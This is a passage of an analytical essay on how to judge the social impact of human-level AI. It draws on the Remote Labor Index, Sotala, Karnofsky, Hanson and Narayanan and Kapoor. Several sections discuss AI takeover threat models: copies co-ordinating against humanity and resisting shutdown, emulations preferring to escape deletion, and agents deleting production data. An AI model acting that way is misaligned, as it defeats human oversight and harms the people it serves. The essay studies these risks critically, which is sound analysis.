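# Judging the social impact of human-level AI without knowing what form it will take

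## The question and its basic terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the work of a skilled person working remotely at a computer, such as writing software, preparing accounts, drafting a contract, analysing data or planning a project. No existing system does all of this to a professional standard, but people already have to make decisions that depend on how such systems would affect society. For example, a labour ministry chooses which training courses to fund, a legislature writes rules that will stay in force for a decade, and an electricity company decides whether to build capacity for more data centres.

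The question is how much anyone can say about the social impact of human-level AI before knowing what form it will take. Nobody knows whether the first such system will be one very large model or thousands of small ones working together. An hour of its work might cost a few cents, or more than a lawyer charges. It might work alone for months or stop every hour for instructions. Planning is hard without these details because some preparations take years. Planners who wait to find out may start too late, and those who guess may prepare for the wrong thing.

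### A definition by ability

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post about whether AI systems could overpower humanity, uses as its standard a hypothetical system that has no body but can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". Other writers use different standards, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post by a professor of entrepreneurship, requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer.

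The choice matters in practice because a well-educated adult with no engineering training cannot check the load on a bridge. A system could therefore meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be unable to do an engineering firm's technical work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, adopts Morris and colleagues' distinction between the depth of a system's abilities (how well it performs) and their breadth (over how many kinds of task). Human-level AI needs both, whereas a chess program has great depth but hardly any breadth.

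*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" gives no fixed point of reference, because people differ so much in education, culture and the tools they have. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This seems right for theories of intelligence, but a question about social impact needs more or less that sociological comparison, since an employer makes it when choosing between hiring a person and running a program. Some vagueness remains because skilled workers differ, and a system that could replace the average translator might not be able to replace the best one.

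*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a different objection, that definitions in terms of "cognitive tasks" leave out physical ones such as walking and so are not general at all. Anyone who uses the remote-work definition can concede this. Human-level AI in that sense could not do a nurse's job, and could do only part of a site manager's. The paper also insists that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. The remote-work definition has an advantage here, because researchers can measure it fairly directly.

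The best-known attempt is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields from animation to architecture. In the procedure described in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI system receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Expert reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and had a median price of $200. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge, so it covers only part of remote work.

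Current systems fall short of the definition, though by much less than a year ago. The best system passed on 2.5% of the projects when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for the best system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, as reproduced in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. One Useful Thing calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

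### What the definition leaves open

Suppose a small company needs its annual accounts drawn up from scanned receipts. One system uses a single large model and finishes in an hour for two dollars. Another divides the receipts among forty small models and has a further model check the sums. A third takes three weeks and costs more than an accountant. All three produce correct accounts, and the company could not tell from the accounts which system had produced them. All three systems have human-level ability at this job.

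These systems would affect society very differently. The two-dollar system could take over most bookkeeping as soon as firms bought it, while the three-week system would change almost nothing until its price fell. A law that applied only to models above a certain size would cover the single large model but miss the forty small ones. The systems differ in form, meaning how a system is built and how it runs: its architecture, its cost, its skills (which may be very uneven), its autonomy, and whether it is one agent or many.

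Cost alone can vary a great deal among systems of similar ability. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. But even if Astra's relative cost were four times what OpenAI claims, Fable would still cost five times as much per task for work of roughly the same quality.

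### Training, running, copies and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for turning an input into an output. In training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new input, such as a question or a file. A developer pays to train each version once, and somebody pays to run the model every time it is used. Cold Takes compares these two costs to what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs one person to run Windows on a laptop.

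Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model takes a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, while running it takes a certain rate, measured in FLOP per second. Cold Takes adapts its figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing power that human-level AI might require: 10³⁰ FLOP to train a system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it. The gap between these two numbers is why the author expects hundreds of millions of copies.

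A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and many copies can run at once. They all have the same weights and differ only in what they are working on, so starting another takes more hardware but no more training.

An agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. It receives a goal, chooses a step (open a file, search the web, write some code), gets the result back, and chooses the next step. The original agents on the Remote Labor Index, for example, had tools for making images, speech and video, and a budget of up to $30 per project. One agent may use several copies of a model, or each copy may run as a separate agent. The software also affects the results. The Center for AI Safety tested the models behind its July scores with stronger software than before, so some of the improvement may have come from the software.

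### Lower bounds, forecasts and scenarios

Claims about the impact of human-level AI come in several kinds that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A benefits office has a backlog of 10,000 appeals. A caseworker takes five hours to read the file and draft a decision for each appeal, or 50,000 hours in total.

Somebody now argues that if an AI system drafts decisions as well and as fast as a caseworker, and the office can run 100 copies of it round the clock, then the copies can do at least 2,400 hours of drafting a day and finish the backlog of drafts within 21 days. This is a lower bound, meaning a claim that the impact would be at least a certain size if the stated premises hold. The person making it does not need to know how the system works inside. If the system is faster than a caseworker, or the office can run 500 copies, the drafts will be ready sooner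 and the claim will still be true. The claim fails only if a premise is false, for example if the system needs a caseworker's help with every tenth file or the office can't afford 100 copies.

A forecast about the same office might be that it will probably have cleared its backlog with AI by 2031. Here the speaker claims, with some degree of confidence, that the premises will come true by a certain date, and events can prove that claim wrong.

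A scenario is an imagined course of events that can be useful even if it is unlikely. Suppose the office hands all its drafting to AI copies in 2030, and six months later a journalist discovers that every copy has misread the same clause of the law. The head of the office can ask what she would do next, and may notice that she has no procedure for reopening thousands of decisions at once.

The same numbers can be used for more than one of these. A footnote in Cold Takes describes Cotra's report as a "bounding exercise" that does not literally predict a single AI system trained in a single massive run. The post then treats the report as if it did, to keep the example concrete and simple. That is a reasonable way to explain an idea, and the post is open about it. But a critic who shows that human-level AI will not arrive as one system from one training run has refuted only the example and still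 has to address the bound.

### Capacity and realised impact

The 21-day figure for the benefits office measures capacity, which is what a system could do if people used it fully. Realised impact is what changes in the world. Suppose the law requires an official to read and sign every decision, and the office has ten officials who can each handle 20 a day. Then 10,000 appeals take 50 working days, however fast the AI drafts the decisions. This step is a bottleneck, meaning that extra cognitive work from the AI does not speed it up. A lower bound on capacity therefore gives no lower bound on realised impact without additional premises about the officials.

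The management of Upwork, the platform that supplied the projects for the Remote Labor Index, said in early 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. The number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the platform's whole market. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, since clients may have had other reasons to post less work. But contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, though the average income from each fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects, but both companies have a commercial interest in that result.

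It is a little surprising that entry-level work was already shrinking when agents could rarely finish a freelance project alone. Before July 2026, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Huxiu suggests that clients who once paid for a simple translation or poster can now make it with a chatbot, so they never post the job. If so, realised impact does not always lag behind what systems can do unaided, because people may benefit a good deal from a system that still requires their help.

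AI's effect on whole economies looks small so far. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI, but executives reported close to zero net effect on employment over three years. The executives estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.2 percentage points a year.

Part of the explanation may lie in what the systems can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. They count such a result as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the rest. Epoch handed over one job, making basic charts, only once a model produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If this is right, a system can improve for years with little visible effect on a task and then take it over rather suddenly.

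### Three positions

People who argue about the social impact of human-level AI mostly take one of three positions. Some think human-level ability is enough for a large impact, because software with human skills can run in enormous numbers, work at high speed and share what it learns. Others think bottlenecks will keep the impact gradual, because running experiments, getting approvals and reorganising firms take time that extra thinking can't eliminate. A third group thinks the impact depends on the form the AI takes, so nobody can say much about how large it will be without knowing what the systems cost, what they are bad at and how far they can work alone.

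A person can hold more than one of these views at once, as the benefits office example shows. Someone who holds the first view would point to the 2,400 hours of drafting a day and ask what else an office could do with them. Someone who believes in bottlenecks would point to the ten officials and add that changing the law on signatures might take longer than clearing the backlog. Someone who thinks that form decides the matter would want to know, before discussing either point, what it costs to run 100 copies for three weeks and how many of the 10,000 drafts a caseworker would have to correct.

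## The case that human-level ability is enough for a large impact

Some people think AI with human-level ability would be enough to transform society, even if no program ever becomes more intelligent than people. Arguments about the effects of advanced AI often start from a machine far more intelligent than any person, but theirs does not. The idea is older than chatbots, and several of the writers who developed it were thinking of computer copies of human brains.

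### Four groups of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways in which a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. Sotala counts anything that helps such a mind achieve its goals as an advantage, including money and allies as well as reasoning. He sorts the advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of the human mind.

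The hardware advantages are the simplest. If one computer can run a digital mind at the speed of a human brain, a slightly better one might run it 10% faster, which would give it more than an extra month of thinking every year. Speed is harder to gain when the better computer has more processors instead of faster ones, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for the results of others. By Amdahl's law, if n processors can share a fraction f of a program's work, they run the program 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as a single processor would. When f is 0.9, a thousand processors are not quite ten times as fast as one. A mind might still use the extra processors to consider more possibilities at once.

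A digital mind might also improve its own software, for example by replacing a slow algorithm with a faster one. Such changes can improve performance more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 due to better hardware and roughly 43,000 due to better algorithms. More speculatively, a mind could design itself a new sense for reading computer code, much as vision lets people see objects, or remove its tendency to get bored.

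The group on co-operation includes copying. By the paper's estimate, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child then usually still had to learn a trade. A copy of a digital mind needs no upbringing and can start work at once. Copies might also co-operate without conflict and pass fully learned skills to one another. The last group consists of human errors that a digital mind might avoid. For instance, people estimating how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far.

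Few of these advantages come with every possible digital mind. Sotala concludes that the hardware advantages require hardware to keep improving, that copying requires enough hardware to run the copies, and that nearly all the others require minds that somebody can modify. If general intelligence is a jumble of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, improving a mind might be difficult and slow. Current models seem to fall somewhere between easy and hard to modify. Developers can change a model by training it further, without understanding how it works. This may be enough to add a skill, but it falls far short of designing a new sense.

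The paper also reports Bach's objection that companies, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would give organisations more power without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people, which is rather like adding processors, but cannot make them think faster. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and small groups inside it can divert it from its original goals. Sotala seems right about speed, but the point about efficiency depends on whether copies of an AI would work together better than employees do, which is still in doubt.

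In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher examined how well the survey supports what he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that an AI of more than human intelligence would have decisive advantages over people. He found "a reasonably powerful case" that was not quite enough by itself. The advantages must also be of a kind that would let machines design ever more intelligent machines or that could bring disaster on humanity, and Danaher thought the links to both outcomes were a little sketchy. He also questioned whether machines would co-operate perfectly, since self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants do not co-operate perfectly.

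Sotala had already conceded part of this by calling it an open question how far digital minds could realise their advantages. But Danaher also remarked that an AI with hostile goals would be nothing new to worry about if its abilities were no greater than a human's, because people already have to deal with hostile humans. The argument from numbers appeared nine years later. Its author was not responding to Danaher, but the argument is in effect an answer to this remark, because how worrying hostile people are depends a good deal on how many of them there are.

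### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could be a danger to humanity even without superintelligence. His 2022 Cold Takes post on whether AI could defeat humanity describes the familiar argument about superintelligence, then sets it aside. In that argument, a machine with "cognitive superpowers" hacks computers, manipulates people and invents weapons.

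Using estimates from Cotra's report, Karnofsky argues that whoever trained one human-level AI system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number, perhaps into the billions, by earning money to rent more computers or by finding ways to run on less computing power. Each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, and Karnofsky thinks their economy could end up at least as large as the human one.

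He concludes that such a population would threaten civilisation if it set out to disempower people. But Cold Takes only assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems co-ordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so to later posts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this route to power "supernumerosity", to distinguish it from the "supercapability" of a very intelligent machine. They also say it depends on the systems co-operating.

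Cold Takes argues that the copies could be dangerous even without bodies, and compares them to people on another planet. Suppose a highly skilled population there, comparable in size to Earth's and growing fast, was trying to bring down civilisation on Earth and could reach it only through the Internet. Most people would presumably find this alarming, even though nobody on the other planet is more intelligent than people on Earth or could physically attack them.

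The comparison with people on another planet answers the objection that AIs lack bodies better than the objection that humans could shut them down. The people on the other planet have their own power stations and computers, well out of reach, whereas AI copies would at first run in data centres that humans own and could unplug. Karnofsky considers this objection and thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself. He may be right, but the number of copies alone does not establish this, because it also depends on what they could do. He responds more briefly to readers who expect the AIs of rival companies and governments to keep one another in check. If the AIs are willing to side with each other against people, he says, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

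The distant population would affect us even if it were friendly and its members only wanted work. Every employer of translators, accountants or programmers could hire them from another planet, perhaps for little more than the cost of electricity. People would keep control of the world, but many would have to look for a different job.

Karnofsky argues from the number of AIs because people disagree about what superintelligence means and what it could do. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says one can make the entire case for being extremely concerned about AI while assuming that it never becomes smarter than a human. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, thinks many people reject the usual story because they expect diminishing returns to being smarter, and he regrets that so few have presented them with the argument from numbers. However, Karnofsky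 assumes AIs as capable as the most capable humans, a higher standard than a skilled remote worker. He also reminds listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

### Copied brains as a minimal case

Thinking about emulated brains is one way to judge the impact of a machine with all the skills of a remote worker without knowing how to build one from scratch or how it would behave. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each part responds to the others. They take a brain apart, record all its parts and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. The model would then respond to questions just as the original person would have. Building this emulation, or upload, would not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares it to porting, in which an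 engineer moves a program to a new kind of computer without needing to know how the program works.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation of it would be an AI, so there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. Some philosophers deny that an emulation would really think or understand. Chalmers puts this objection aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with the right outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, likewise argues that emulations, with or without mental states, could replace people in almost any cognitive task.

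Chalmers doubts that brain emulation alone would lead to superintelligence, because past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But this fixed level of ability makes emulation useful for setting a lower bound on the impact of human-level AI. An emulated accountant would be as good at accounting as the original, with the same gaps in her knowledge. Any additional impact would have to come from copying her or running her on faster hardware.

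Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer. Suppose an emulated lawyer is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and an investor lends the money for the hardware. The copying continues until wages for contract law fall close to the lowest that any such lawyer would accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs, although there are now more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman. Hanson expects wages to fall while total wealth rises. This differs a little from Karnofsky's picture, in which each AI can earn a lot by human standards. But billions of poor copies could still have an enormous combined income.

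Copying alone can also make each worker more productive. In an example from Shulman, an employer saves the state of an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well, then starts a fresh copy from that state for every short job and deletes it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Nobody has to understand or alter the brain, so freedom from fatigue, which Sotala lists under self-improvement, may not require a modifiable mind. However, the worker has to accept deletion, and Shulman points out that emulations who cared about their own survival would prefer to escape.

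Hanson's *The Age of Em* later described an economy of emulations in much more detail, including output that may double every few weeks. A critique published by Econlib (2016) grants the technology but calls the reasoning "not very rigorous" in substance. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, observes that Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. The smaller claim that copies of a skilled worker can do more work than one does not depend on the details of that economy.

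Treating human-level AI as an emulated person assumes little about its intelligence but a lot about its other abilities. An emulated accountant could work for months without supervision, get used to a new employer's habits and notice when a client was lying, because the original accountant could. Another kind of human-level AI might do the accounts equally well but be unable to do any of this. Emulations might also need far more computing power. The estimates that Sotala quotes for running one at human speed range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, while each of Karnofsky's copies needs only 10¹⁴. Enough computing power for a hundred million of Karnofsky's copies could run at most ten thousand emulations, and on the highest estimate not even one.

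### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in quite this form, but what they have in common comes to roughly the following:

1. Some AI system can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely can do. (This is the starting assumption.)
2. People can make exact copies of the system without training it again. (This follows from its being software.)
3. Running a copy is cheap enough for somebody to run a very large number of them. (This assumes something about form.)
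4. A copy can work faster than a person. (This assumes something about form.)
5. Somebody can modify the copies, for example to give all of them a skill that one has learned. (This assumes something about form.)
6. There is enough useful work for the copies to do, or they act together towards a goal of their own. (This is about the world and the copies' behaviour.)
7. Extra copies and extra speed never lower the impact. (This is usually left unstated.)
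8. Therefore the impact is at least as large as that of adding a very large number of skilled remote workers to the world.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls easy and exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software, provided that hardware is available. If a system needs a warehouse full of computers to match one accountant, its owner can copy the file in minutes, but running the copy takes a second warehouse. Even if the argument assumes only human-level ability, the number of copies that people actually run therefore depends on how much hardware each one needs, which depends on the form the AI takes.

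Running a digital mind faster also costs more, because it takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. But an owner with a fixed budget may have to choose between ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed, so it would be a mistake to multiply the largest plausible number of copies by the highest plausible speed. Hanson adds that very fast uploads might not repay their cost at first, because most of their colleagues would be ordinary people and most physical processes would still run at a human pace.

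The argument doesn't require copies that are faster than humans or easy to modify. Karnofsky's first several hundred million copies work at roughly human speed, and nobody has to alter them. Higher speed or easy modification would add to the impact, but the argument would stand without either because it rests on the number of copies. It does require copies to be cheap to run, since otherwise there could not be so many of them.

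AIs would have to act together to take over, but not to have a large economic impact. Hanson expects uploads to become very numerous, but he does not expect them to revolt if people treat them well. He observes that most societies contain groups that could seize power if they co-ordinated. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and might wonder who would be next. Revolt is more common among groups that live apart from the rest of society, so Hanson advises people to let uploads live, work and trade among them, and not to treat uploads as property. Karnofsky and Hanson agree on the numbers but come to very different conclusions about the danger, mainly because Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs share a hostile purpose.

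### When more copies could mean less impact

The premise that extra copies and speed never lower the impact is plausible as a claim about capacity. A benefits office with 500 copies can switch off 400 of them and do whatever an office with 100 could, and the owner of a fast system can always run it slowly. This defence works only if an owner controls the system. Sotala grants that copying might be a disadvantage for uploads who co-operate no better than present-day people. They would compete for work until each earned only enough to pay for its hardware, and if they had no owner, nobody could simply switch off the surplus.

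Realised impact also depends on how people react. Imagine two insurance companies. One quietly uses 200 copies of an AI to assess claims, and after ten years the job of claims assessor has mostly disappeared. The other starts two million copies in a week and dismisses its whole staff. The newspapers find out, and within a month the government bans automated assessment, so the second company changes less than the first despite having used ten thousand times as many copies.

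Hanson expected this kind of reaction. He thought governments might ban uploading or severely restrict copying, given how voters respond to competition from foreign workers. He doubted that such laws would hold, because without a world government some country would develop uploads anyway. Computers would also get cheaper in the meantime, so although a ban would reduce the impact for some years, it could make the eventual change more sudden and its impact greater.

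Shulman gives a similar reason for doubting national regulation. A country that allowed emulations could grow so fast that its rivals would have to drop their own restrictions or accept its dominance. Chalmers reports discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This is one anecdote, but it shows how competition could discourage a government from passing a ban.

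Chalmers calls anything that stops a capacity from having its effect a "defeater". His examples include disasters, a lack of interest in building the system, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He was writing about superintelligence, and he considered these defeaters a more serious obstacle to it than any limit on intelligence itself. Human-level AI could meet the same defeaters, since people may decide not to use the copies.

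Bales and colleagues discuss a related objection to arguments about catastrophe, which is that people design AI systems and can regulate them, and that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid disasters. They reply that developers may find it hard to foresee how a system will misbehave, so good intentions and sensible rules might not be enough. This is a reason to doubt that regulation will always work, but a lower bound on realised impact would require reason to think that regulation will always, or nearly always, fail.

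Large numbers of copies might make people more likely to try to shut them down, but also make that harder to do. A hospital that uses three copies can easily unplug them, but if a country's hospitals, banks and power grid all run on copies, shutting them down might do more harm than leaving them running. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. Whether more copies lead to more or less impact may therefore depend on how early people become alarmed, which we can't predict from the premises about copying or speed.

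A defender of the argument could reply that a society which has to outlaw a technology has already felt its impact. This is fair, and it supports a weaker version of the lower bound, in which either the copies change a great deal or people make a great effort to stop them. But this version is less useful to the people who need advice. A labour ministry would want to fund quite different training courses if emulated accountants were widespread than if the country had just banned them.

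## The case that bottlenecks keep the impact gradual

The impact of human-level AI could arrive slowly even without government bans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary delays to spread the economic effects over decades, however quickly the systems improve. They made this case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and have defended and extended it since.

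Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still be important. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that annual growth during that revolution averaged less than 3%, and that it was remarkable because growth continued for decades. They leave open whether AI will also bring sustained growth, because they think that depends on what people do with it.

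### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist. A hospital can't do much with it until a company builds a program that works with patient records. Some radiologists then use the program for second opinions and learn which mistakes to watch for. Years later the hospital might let the program clear healthy patients without a radiologist, but only after somebody has settled who pays when it misses a tumour.

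Each stage moves at its own pace. Methods are improving rapidly, and a company can release a new model to millions of users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect users to change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions are harder to predict because many people may have to agree before anything changes. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

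Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He speculates that if code becomes cheap and reliable enough, each team might have its own software instead of sharing one program with a billion other users. Firms might then write most of their software themselves and have little use for software companies, which would be a far bigger change than giving programmers a better tool.

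Some delays end abruptly, though. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use of the thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. The earlier figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that having access to a technology is different from using it, but much of this delay came from the product's design, which OpenAI could change for everyone at once.

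### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Two copies of the same accounting model, for example, have the same capability. But if a company lets one copy only suggest ledger entries and gives the other the password to its bank account to pay invoices, that access gives the second copy much more power.

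Narayanan and Kapoor think many warnings about AI confuse what a system can do with what people let it do. They give the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose description of "powerful AI" mixes abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, with permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. People can withhold these permissions however capable the systems become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial interests, backed by regulation where necessary, to keep AI under oversight. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarises the original essay, reports that they expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it. Narayanan compares this kind of worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

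The distinction is useful, but people who can withhold power won't necessarily do so. Narayanan himself says that many companies rushed to automate their business with agents and are now discovering the problems this causes, such as agents deleting production data. Those companies may be more careful next time, as he would expect, but they had already given the agents the power to do the damage. A capable system can also gain power that nobody gave it. For example, one that is very good at finding weaknesses in software might be able to break into computers without being given a password.

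Slow adoption gives little protection against people who want to do harm. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society instead of relying on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* by the journalist Thompson (2026), who agrees with them about the labour market but thinks the dangers of AI may justify extraordinary government action.

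The argument about slow adoption therefore doesn't answer Karnofsky's fear of a takeover, since hostile AI copies would not wait for hospitals to rewrite their rules either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that fear separately, by arguing that people can keep AI under control even if its goals differ from theirs, and that this does not look especially hard. They say a reader can coherently accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of safety.

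### Why they reject "human-level" as a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think the builders of AGI will not be able to be sure when they have succeeded, and that AGI will not change the world at once. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, whose builders knew it worked and which changed world politics almost immediately. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI while others saw only a modest improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a company announces it has built AGI, businesses and governments have no reason to act differently the next day.

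They find a flaw in every type of definition. OpenAI's, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the world as much as the AI system. However capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on test scores have the opposite problem, because developers can work towards the test without making anything useful.

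Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which also denies that AGI is already here. But it concludes that people should agree on clearer milestones, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want them to stop treating AGI as a milestone at all. Clearer milestones seem worth having even if nothing dramatic happens when a system passes one. A high score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, is at least evidence of useful work.

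Most of these objections do not apply to a lower bound, because it does not depend on anyone noticing when the first human-level system appears. It would be a problem for the lower bound if no system could ever do a skilled remote worker's job, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that. They do question what the comparison with humans means.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human ability depends mainly on tools, including AI, and that a fair comparison would therefore set AI against people who also have AI. They accept that computers beat everyone at chess, where a great deal of calculation gives a decisive advantage, but think few real-world tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple automated tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

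The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had always meant people with tools. They think a good team can already extract nearly all the useful information from the available data, so faster thinking would add little.

This also affects how much an advantage in speed or numbers is worth. If a bank's rival starts using a million AI analysts, the bank can use a million too. But if the bank requires a person to read every analysis before it makes a trade, the AI analysts will produce far more than its staff can read, and a rival that skips the reading will trade sooner, though perhaps more recklessly. Access to AI may preserve the balance between organisations, but it doesn't guarantee that the people in them will still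 have much to do.

### What happened with electricity

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through belts and gears. When generators became available, many owners tried replacing the steam engine with one and changing nothing else. Narayanan says that the results disappointed them, and that it took 40 years to work out what to do instead. Because power could go wherever there was a wire, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work was done. They also had to change how they trained and hired people, and governments had to write new labour laws.

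Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Henry Ford's moving assembly line started in 1913, and American manufacturers made their largest gains from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but wants other episodes given equal weight. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, while the boom from information technology ended disappointingly early. Judging by these cases, nobody can predict the timing or size of an economic effect from the technology alone. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general point, but it also makes the 40 years electricity took a poor guide to how long AI will take.

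An electric motor could not draw a new floor plan for the factory or teach the workers how to use it, but human-level AI could do much of the equivalent work. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, test the result, draft new job descriptions and answer employees' questions at any hour. Delays that consist of skilled work at a computer might therefore shrink as that work gets cheaper.

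Other delays would remain, such as the time it takes to pass a law or build up a record that an insurer will trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to matter most, because earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI can help with. They concede that AI has one advantage over earlier technologies, since companies can give users new abilities immediately, but they think this speeds up the whole process only slightly.

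Narayanan applies the idea to programming. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work even before AI. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it, and AI is not reducing this part. If so, a tool that wrote perfect code instantly would make the whole job at most one and a half times as fast. But this is evidence about today's coding agents. A system that could do everything a skilled remote worker does could also ask customers what they need and maintain the program, although customers might still want a person to be responsible for it.

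### Could anyone employ hundreds of millions of new workers?

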